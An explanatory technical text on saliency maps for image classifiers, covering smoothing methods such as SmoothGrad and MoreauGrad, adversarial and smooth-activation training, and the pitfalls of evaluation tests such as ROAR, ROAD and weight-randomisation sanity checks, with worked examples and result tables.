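Suppose σ = 0.1 and two pixels have shares of 0.9 and 0.3. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.05, the first share is still at least 0.78 and the second at most 0.49, so their order can't reverse. The guarantee for this pair holds up to a length of about 0.09. In a colour photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over all 150,528 values would alter each by about 0.0002, far less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The guarantee therefore covers only very small changes unless the noise is large or the shares are far apart.

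Selection also discards the sign and size of each derivative. In the running example at the origin, with σ = 0.1, suppose we select the variable with the larger absolute derivative in each copy. This selects x₂ in 67% of copies, so the map is (0.33, 0.67) and ranks x₂ first, while plain SmoothGrad ranks x₁ first. The map gives weight to both variables even though each copy selects only one, so selection does not guarantee a sparse map.

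### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, replace averaging with a search for a nearby input. Their surrogate is the Moreau envelope, which for an input x and a setting ρ > 0 is

f^ρ(x) = min over z of [ f(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2ρ) ].

The search looks for an input z that lowers the score, but the second term charges for the distance travelled. A small ρ makes distance expensive and keeps z close to x. If z* is the best point, the gradient of the envelope is

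(x − z*) / ρ,

which *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) lists among the standard facts about envelopes of convex functions. The map is therefore the shift from x to z*, reversed and rescaled. A pixel scores highly if the search had to change it a lot.

Because the map is a shift, a penalty on the shift makes the map sparse. Zhang and Farnia add an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute changes:

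min over z of [ f(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2ρ) + η · Σᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ| ].

To see the effect, set the derivative with respect to zᵢ to zero. If gᵢ is the derivative of f at z*, the score (xᵢ − z*ᵢ)/ρ comes out as

sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − η, 0).

Every derivative shrinks toward 0 by η, and any derivative with magnitude η or less becomes exactly 0. A quadratic penalty alone wouldn't produce these zeros, because it barely penalizes tiny changes, so every feature with a nonzero derivative would move a little. A group version of the sparsity penalty keeps or drops sets of pixels together.

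The table gives the maps for the running example at the origin, with ρ = 0.1.

| L1 penalty η | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.34 |

Without the penalty, MoreauGrad behaves much like SmoothGrad and ranks x₁ first. The search for x₂ stops before the sine wave's nearest low point because going further would gain nothing. A penalty of 1.2 produces a perfectly sparse map, but it drops x₁, the variable with the larger effect over long distances. This happens because the penalty compares slopes near the input, where the function is steeper in x₂. A sparse MoreauGrad map can therefore leave out the wrong feature, depending on the size of the changes the user has in mind.

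The search can also go wrong, because a network's score may have several low points nearby. *MoreauPruner* (2024), which uses the same construction to decide which weights to delete from a language model, first blurs the function with Gaussian noise. The paper proves that the search then has a single solution if ρ is small enough for the amount of blur. Even then, the search for each map requires many gradient computations. Zhang and Farnia report better results than standard gradient-based methods give on common image data sets.

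### Training with a smooth activation

If the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient cause the grain, another option is to train a network without them. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each ReLU with the function

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The slope of SoftPlus rises gradually instead of jumping. With β = 0.9, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between x = −2.4 and x = 2.4.

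A bound from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, explains why this should steady the gradient. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), the raw gradients at two inputs differ by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

H″ measures how fast the activation's slope changes. It is unbounded for a ReLU, but never exceeds β/4 for SoftPlus, which is 0.225 at β = 0.9. The bound doesn't cover deep networks, where rapid changes can build up across many layers even if each activation is smooth.

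In small networks trained on Imagenette, the smooth activation reduced the raw gradient's expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202, a larger drop than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. The explanation gap is 0, as it is for any network's own raw gradient, so it does not measure how much the smooth network differs from the ReLU network.

The smooth networks also learned more slowly. To compare networks at similar performance, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at a validation accuracy of 60%, which is low for a task with ten easily distinguished classes. When they trained without this limit for about 200 epochs, smoother activations gave lower validation accuracy, and the link between activation and grain became less clear. Batch normalisation generally increased the fine grain substantially, while adding Gaussian noise to the training images made almost no difference.

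### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was designed to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling a network. At each step, an algorithm searches for the change δ, limited to ε per pixel, that raises the training loss the most, and the network then learns from the altered image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. A linear model shows why this can also make gradients sparse. The worst change lowers the score w·x by ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|, so training against it discourages a large sum of absolute weights. This is the same kind of L1 penalty that MoreauGrad puts on the shift, but it acts on the model's weights. If a pixel helps only slightly, its weight adds more vulnerability than benefit, so the weight tends towards 0.

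Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks had much sparser maps, which followed the outlines of objects. They judged the maps by eye, but also tested what the networks relied on by using style transfer, which changes a photograph's textures but keeps its shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy was 72.0% on clean images and 7.3% on restyled ones, while an adversarially trained network's was 54.4% and 18.8%. Lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because a third network, trained normally but with a clean accuracy of only 60.4%, scored 7.2% on restyled images. The adversarially trained network depended less on texture, so its cleaner map reflects a change in what it had learned.

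Shaping a network's gradients during training can also make it more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, made networks harder to fool on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training them to have small gradients that pointed in the same direction as maps taken from a robust network. SmoothGrad maps worked better as targets than raw gradients. Noack and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network.

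### Sparsity, stability and accuracy

Bhusal and colleagues measured several of these effects together. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that smooths the network's internal activations. If A is the set of activations after the first convolutional or residual block, the extra block computes

A + Conv(G(A)),

where G blurs each channel with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter and Conv is a learned mixture of the blurred channels. The original activations also pass through unblurred, so the block doesn't remove fine detail by itself. Training determines how much influence the blurred copy has.

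The table shows results for the raw gradient. FMNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Relative output stability compares changes in the map with changes in the logits, and lower values are better. The faithfulness score comes from removing the highest-ranked pixels, and higher values are better.

| Data set | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability | Faithfulness score |
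|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
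| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three data sets, but only slightly on ImageNette, where accuracy fell most. It also worsened relative output stability. The smoothing block recovered about 80% of this loss of stability on ImageNette, 65% on FMNIST and only 5% on CIFAR-10. With these Gaussian filters, no smoothed network was more stable than the ordinarily trained one. On ImageNette, though, replacing the Gaussian filter with a mean filter gave a stability score of 2.52, better than the ordinary network's 2.74.

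Bhusal and colleagues interpret the worse stability as a trade-off, in which maps change noticeably although the logits barely move. A simpler possible explanation is that the measure divides by the change in the network's output, and adversarial training makes that output respond less to small changes. Suppose a map changes by 50% while the logits move by 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. If retraining halves how far the logits move and the map still changes by 50%, the ratio doubles to 5, although the map is as steady as before. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images and compared the maps directly, using structural similarity, the adversarially trained networks had steadier maps on all three data sets, and smoothing improved them further.

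The faithfulness scores have a similar weakness, because each row tests a different network. A network whose output falls quickly when any pixels are removed can score higher without a better map. The scores also don't fully support the claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness. For integrated gradients, the score on FMNIST was 0.32 with ordinary training, 0.31 with adversarial training and 0.28 with smoothing. On ImageNette, smoothing lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.38, above the ordinary network's 0.33.

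Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network was which, and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
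| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When students compared the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained network's as sharper but incomplete.

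The study measures plausibility, since nobody checked whether the students had understood the networks' decisions correctly. The trust ratings call for caution because students trusted the ordinary networks least, although these were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the networks they trusted most. The other networks do resist attacks far better (on CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was 53.9% accurate under attack and the ordinary one 4.8%), but a saliency map for a single image doesn't show this.

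### Which model the map explains

One objection to retraining is that the new network's map doesn't explain the old network. If a bank has refused a loan using f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), it could train a replacement that computes just x₁. The replacement's raw gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, which is sparse, stable and exact, but the applicant can't learn from it whether a small change in x₂ would have reversed the refusal. Zhang and Zhu's experiment suggests that this problem also affects real networks, because their retrained networks relied on different features of the same photographs.

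The objection does not apply when the retrained network is the one that makes the decisions, because its raw gradient then describes the network in use. The same reasoning applies to SmoothGrad. If someone ran the classifier on many noisy copies of each image and based decisions on the average score, the blurred model would be the deployed model. SmoothGrad would produce the same map as before, but the map would now estimate the deployed model's exact gradient. Each prediction would require running the network dozens of times.

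Retraining is an option for a team that has not yet settled on a network, but it doesn't help someone investigating a decision already made. The team's main concern is how much retraining reduces accuracy, which varies between methods. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, added a training penalty on differences between the gradients at neighbouring inputs. The penalty covers both the distance and the angle between the two gradients, so the network can't satisfy it merely by shrinking its gradients. They report much steadier maps on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy.

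Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, trained networks to imitate human explanations, which improved their accuracy. He also links robustness to explanations that agree with human reasoning, especially in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the distance the input moves. This constraint limits the size of the gradient, but the gradient can still jump. The function |x|, for example, satisfies the constraint, yet its slope switches from −1 to 1 at 0. Fel also found that saliency maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones, so a quieter map may not justify a large loss of accuracy. On ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues' smoothed network misclassified 33.4% of clean images, against 3.7% for the ordinary network, and the Gini index of its raw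 gradient was 0.03 higher.

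## Tests used to compare saliency methods

A team needs to know whether a less noisy saliency map is better before giving up accuracy for it. Most tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. Others randomise the network or use data in which researchers have planted the important feature. The results depend heavily on details of the procedure. In one experiment, a SmoothGrad variant moved from last place to first when the researchers changed how they filled in the removed pixels.

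### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their scores in the map.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked pixels, replace a few at a time with a fill value, such as black or the average colour.
3. Record the class score after each step and plot it against the share of pixels removed.
4. Compute the area under the curve.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that alter pixels as the most popular kind for images. In a deletion test, a small area under the score curve is good, because the score should fall quickly if the most important pixels go first. An insertion test starts from an image with every pixel replaced by filler and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

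The fill value can determine which saliency map scores better. For f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (0.5, 0.6, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the raw gradient is (3, 2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives (0, 0.2, 0.5), which ranks x₃ first.

| Fill | Map | Score after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | A | 3.7, 2.2, 1.0, 0 | 1.68 |
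| Black (0) | B | 3.7, 2.7, 1.5, 0 | 2.02 |
| Grey (0.5) | A | 3.7, 3.7, 3.5, 3.0 | 3.52 |
| Grey (0.5) | B | 3.7, 3.2, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.18 |

Map A wins when removed pixels are painted black, and map B wins when they are painted grey. Neither order is wrong, because painting x₁ grey has no effect when it is already grey, while painting it black removes the largest contribution to the score. The fill plays the same role here as the baseline in integrated gradients. For any linear model, the best removal order under a fill value c ranks pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), which is the integrated gradients map with baseline c. A deletion test that compares integrated gradients maps with different baselines therefore partly measures which baseline matches the fill.

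Filled images also look unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 that was 76.7% accurate on clean photographs fell to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mostly because it hadn't been trained on damaged images. A deletion curve correctly records how the network responds to filled pixels, but a steep fall doesn't show that those pixels held the evidence for the class.

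### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed remove and retrain, or ROAR, to separate the two effects:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour of the data. Make further copies of the data set with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each percentage, train new networks from random weights on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues averaged five networks each time.
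4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing pixels at random.

When the highest-ranked pixels are removed, a good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. A second control was a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by the strength of the edge they lie on, without using the network. The reverse test kept only the highest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy meant a better ranking.

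The table gives percentage accuracy on two photograph datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). On unaltered images, the networks were 66.65% accurate on Birdsnap and 84.54% accurate on Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, remove top 50% | Birdsnap, remove top 90% | Birdsnap, keep top 10% | Food-101, remove top 50% | Food-101, remove top 90% | Food-101, keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
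| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Sobel filter | 56.3 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Raw gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 33.0 | 12.4 | 55.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 55.0 | 67.4 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

In the removal test, the raw gradient did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and SmoothGrad did worse still. Networks trained on Birdsnap photographs that lacked the 90% of pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues concluded that plain SmoothGrad takes much more computation than a single gradient and is no more accurate, while the other two variants are an improvement.

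In Hooker and colleagues' own keeping test, however, SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels preserved more accuracy than those of any other ranking in the table. Hooker and colleagues give this test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly. Still, SmoothGrad came last when the top pixels were removed and first when they were kept, and the pixels at either end of its ranking were enough for nearly full accuracy. An uninformative map would not produce this pattern, since keeping a random 10% of pixels preserved far less accuracy.

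### Why the squared variant did better

Squaring the gradients before averaging them helps partly because it ranks pixels by the size of their derivatives and ignores the sign. Hooker and colleagues ranked the plain average by signed value, which put pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, although changing one of them affects the score as much as changing a pixel with an equally large positive derivative. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the most negative pixels, which may hold strong evidence. But squaring a single gradient without averaging only slightly outperformed a random ranking, so the sign explains little of the gain.

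Squaring before averaging also prevents cancellation. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a bird has a derivative of 2 in half of the noisy copies and −2 in the other half, while a background pixel always has a derivative of 0.1. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 0.1, so the background pixel is removed first. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 4 and 0.01, and VarGrad gives them 4 and 0, so with either method the bird pixel is removed first. Hooker and colleagues found that, for many images, the average gradient was much smaller than the average of the squares, which would make SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly identical.

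The signed average can still describe the network well even if it does poorly on ROAR. Its scores are slopes, which the squared variant and VarGrad don't provide. ROAR uses only the order of the pixels, and the signed average can rank a pixel low because its derivative keeps changing sign, even though that pixel may well hold information about the class.

The shape of the removed area also affects the results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. A network can often make up for a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole missing object this way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested the effect of shape with two rankings that ignore the network. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, retrained networks were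 71.0% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28.2% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. A method can therefore beat scattered random pixels by a wide margin just by removing pixels in blocks, and ROAR's usual random control would not reveal this.

### Holes that give away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the removed pixels are on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can predict the class from their position. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map scores poorly on ROAR.

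To express this mathematically, write C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the filled image. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's class information that the filled image doesn't already provide. If every hole has the same fill colour, a network can locate the holes easily, so the third term is close to 0 and nearly all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

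On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained networks to predict the class from the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This could explain SmoothGrad's odd results in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. If its masks reveal the class, accuracy stays high whether the experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels or keeps them. The explanation is uncertain because the mask experiment used a different data set.

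### Removing pixels without leaving visible holes

ROAD (remove and debias) makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values are unknown too, so ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. Finally, it measures the original network's accuracy on these images, without retraining.

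Rong and colleagues checked whether this makes the results more consistent. They ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under several versions of the test and computed the rank correlation between versions. The correlation is 1 if two versions give the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Versions compared | Fixed fill colour | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first or lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
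| Highest-ranked pixels first or lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's rank in one version of the test barely predicted its rank in another. Filling them from neighbouring pixels made the versions agree much better, and retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

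The new fill also changed which method came first. With a fixed fill, plain SmoothGrad came last among integrated gradients and its three averaged variants when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, as it had in ROAR. With the new fill, it came first and SmoothGrad-Squared came third. The order was the same when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. So the finding that squaring improves SmoothGrad, which ROAR strongly supported, depends at least partly on how ROAR replaces the removed pixels.

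A remaining difference between the two removal orders is not necessarily a fault in the test. Rong and colleagues point out that one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

### A preference for blurry maps

Maps that highlight blocks of pixels still have an advantage under ROAD. Removing an isolated pixel from a patch of even colour hardly changes the image, because the average of its neighbours restores it almost exactly. But if a whole bird is removed, it disappears, because the fill is a smooth blend of the surroundings.

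In one test, Song and colleagues altered finished saliency maps by either blurring them with a Gaussian filter or replacing each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. Neither operation uses the network, the photograph or the label, so neither can add information about the network. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal without access to its source cannot increase the information it carries about that source.

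The test covered nine maps on three data sets at three removal levels, which gives 81 comparisons. The table shows the number in which the altered map did better than the original.

| Test | Highest score nearby | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 | 76 |
| ROAD | 76 | 78 |

Many of the individual gains were small, and Grad-CAM, which is already coarse, showed no clear pattern. But among the unaltered maps, blurrier ones also tended to get better results. Song and colleagues measured blur by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for a blurry map. In ROAR, a linear fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the data set and the removal level.

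*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a comparison that hinted at this. The paper's proposed method scored slightly below Grad-CAM in ROAR on CIFAR-10, but smoothing its maps raised its score to about the same level.

A blurred map's better score may still reflect a real improvement. Averaging noisy measurements makes the result more accurate without adding information, and blurring may similarly make a map better at picking out regions whose removal matters. ROAR cannot distinguish this improvement from the benefit of removing pixels in blocks, which improves the score of even a random rectangle. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report total variation alongside the score. A more direct check is to blur every map by the same amount and see whether the ranking stays the same.

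### Randomising weights or labels

Removal tests compare a saliency map with a network's performance on altered images. The two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* use unaltered images and check whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

In the weight test, the experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output back, until the whole network is random, and recomputes the map after each replacement. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others. If the map barely changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

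In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned a real connection between images and labels. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method isn't explaining the connection that network learned.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were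 randomised.

Taking absolute values can hide the effect of randomising a network, as an example with four pixels shows. Suppose the pixel values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in the random one. Gradient times input gives scores of (0.1, −0.2, 0.8, −0.9) for the trained network and (0.1, 0.2, −0.8, −0.9) for the random one. The absolute scores equal the pixel values in both cases, so their rank correlation is 1, and a viewer who sees them only as brightness would conclude that randomising the network made no difference. The signed scores have a rank correlation of 0.2.

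Failing the weight test is a serious objection to using a method for debugging, but passing it proves little, because a program that ignored the network and returned new random scores every time would also pass. The test is also easier for noisy maps than for smooth ones, because smooth maps tend to resemble one another on some measures. For example, the Grad-CAM maps that Ye and Farnia compared had a similar overall structure even though their brightest pixels overlapped little. Requiring every method to fall below the same similarity therefore puts smooth methods at a disadvantage, whether or not they depend on the weights. A fairer threshold for each method would be the similarity between its maps for unrelated photographs, which shows how alike its maps are by default.

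The data can also change the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. For example, one network learned to classify the shape in an image, and another learned to classify the digit beside it. On these tasks, the raw gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both methods passed, and according to the paper, such tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

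This doesn't cancel the earlier failure. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label often has the strongest edges too, so a partial copy of the image can look like an explanation. When two objects are side by side, the map has to leave one out. Guided backpropagation can apparently do this after training, which makes it useful for finding where a network gets its evidence, although its maps may still be nearly the same for every class.

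### Planted features

In tests with planted features, such as the images with several objects, the experimenter builds the data so that one known part of each image determines the label. The experimenter then trains a network on the data and measures how much of a saliency map's weight falls on that part. Unlike the removal tests, this test needs no fill value, and it gives a blurry map no credit for weight outside the planted region.

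The experimenter must first confirm that the network uses the planted feature, since it can ignore the feature if something else in the image also predicts the label. Altering or isolating the feature and measuring accuracy is enough to confirm this, and Yeh and colleagues did so with their captions. A good score also doesn't show whether the map ranks pixels correctly within the feature, which a user may want to know. If the planted object fills 1,000 pixels, a map with all its weight on the wrong half of them gets the same score as one that ranks them correctly.

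Planting a feature shows where the information about the label is, which may differ from what the network uses. The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues built to validate ROAR contains an example. Each input x has 16 features, generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

where z, η and ε are random, and the label depends on whether z is positive. The list a is nonzero only for the first four features, so the other twelve contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues took the worst possible ranking, which puts those twelve first. Removing features in this order from a trained linear model damaged its accuracy quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR and as an error in the test without retraining.

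The formula suggests a different interpretation. The random quantity η disturbs all 16 features at once, so the uninformative ones can act as suppressors, like the sensor that reads only the disturbance. With enough data, least squares gives feature i a weight proportional to

aᵢ − dᵢ · (a·d) / (‖d‖² + 0.01).

For the twelve uninformative features, aᵢ is 0, but the second term generally isn't. The trained model relies on these features, and removing them without retraining correctly shows this. A model retrained without them can make its predictions from the four informative features.

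ROAR is therefore better suited to finding features that carry information about the label than those one particular network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy drops when pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is plausible, but if accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may still have mattered to the original network, because it may depend on a feature that the retrained network can do without.

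### Do rankings carry over?

Rong and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who compared several tests that don't involve retraining and found very little agreement among them. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues studied six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. When explanations differ this much, the choice of test can easily determine which method looks best.

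Rankings of saliency methods can change with the data set, even when the test and architecture stay the same. In their removal test, Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from photographs and retrained ResNet-50 networks on the altered images, with lower accuracy indicating a better saliency method. On Food-101, squaring and averaging worked better with the raw gradient (8.3% accuracy) than with guided backpropagation (25.0%). The order was reversed on Birdsnap, where accuracy was 12.4% with the raw gradient and 5.2% with guided backpropagation.

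There is even less reason to assume that a ranking from these networks holds for a vision transformer. ROAR, ROAD and the study of blurring all used ResNets, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that averaging reduced graininess much less in a transformer than in a small ReLU network. The tests themselves can also be run on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a transformer that produces its own saliency maps, and compared the maps before and after randomisation. Similarity was low by rank correlation and higher by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so the paper goes too far in taking it as a sign that they show what the model really sees. The result also covers only one model's own maps and doesn't rank SmoothGrad against other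 methods.

Song and colleagues validated their findings mainly on images and expect that the biases may take another form in text. Blocks and blur have such a large effect in photographs because neighbouring pixels resemble each other in a way that neighbouring words don't. A team choosing a saliency method for a language model should therefore test the candidates on that model instead of relying on an image benchmark.

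### Covering all three properties

No single test covers input sensitivity, faithfulness and minimality. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses ROAD to measure faithfulness, along with the Gini index and two measures of stability. It averages each measure over 1,000 test images that all the networks in the comparison classify correctly. This makes the comparison fairer because every network is tested on the same images, but it leaves out misclassified images, which are often the ones a developer most wants to explain.

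The combination still lacks a check that scores match the size of the network's responses, and the Gini index doesn't use the network at all. The following set of tests fixes both problems.

| Property | Test | Comparison to include |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | Infidelity for one small and one large size of perturbation | A map of zeros, which predicts no change |
| Faithfulness to the output when pixels are removed | ROAD, with the highest-ranked pixels first and then the lowest | Random pixels, random rectangles and a blurred copy of the map |
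| Minimality | Gini index, and the number of top-ranked pixels needed to preserve the decision | The same number of random pixels |

The weight test is a useful first step for all three, because a map that doesn't depend on the model's weights isn't worth testing further. If the team can build suitable data, planting a feature in it adds a test case with a known answer. Map stability is also worth reporting, but only alongside infidelity, because a constant map is perfectly stable whether or not it is faithful.

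Scores from two studies are comparable only if the procedures match. Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should always state what counts as an absent feature, what the input is compared with, the path between the two, how the perturbations are drawn, and what quantity the method distributes among the features. Not every item applies to every method. The raw gradient, for example, has no path. For the tests above, a report also needs the following details:

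- The network and its accuracy, the class explained, and whether the output is a logit or a probability.
- Every setting of the saliency method, including the baseline, the noise level, the number of copies, and whether squares or absolute values come before or after averaging.
- How the map was rescaled, and how the colour channels were combined into one score per pixel.
- The fill, the removal order, the share removed at each step, and whether the network was retrained.
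- The formula for each score. As Subhash and colleagues found, papers use the same name for different quantities.
- The number of images, how the researchers selected them, and how much the results vary between images and between repeated runs.

Default settings need particular care outside ordinary photographs. Boggust and colleagues give the example of x-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would mark those pixels as unimportant. A deletion test with a black fill would not reveal the error, because it would leave the same pixels unchanged.

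The results of the random control belong in the report as well, because similar accuracies can reflect very different advantages over random removal. Accuracy after removing SmoothGrad-Squared's top 90% of pixels was 12.4% on Birdsnap and 8.3% on Food-101. Removing random pixels instead left accuracy at 38.1% on Birdsnap and 68.4% on Food-101, so the method's advantage over random was 26 percentage points on Birdsnap and 60 on Food-101.
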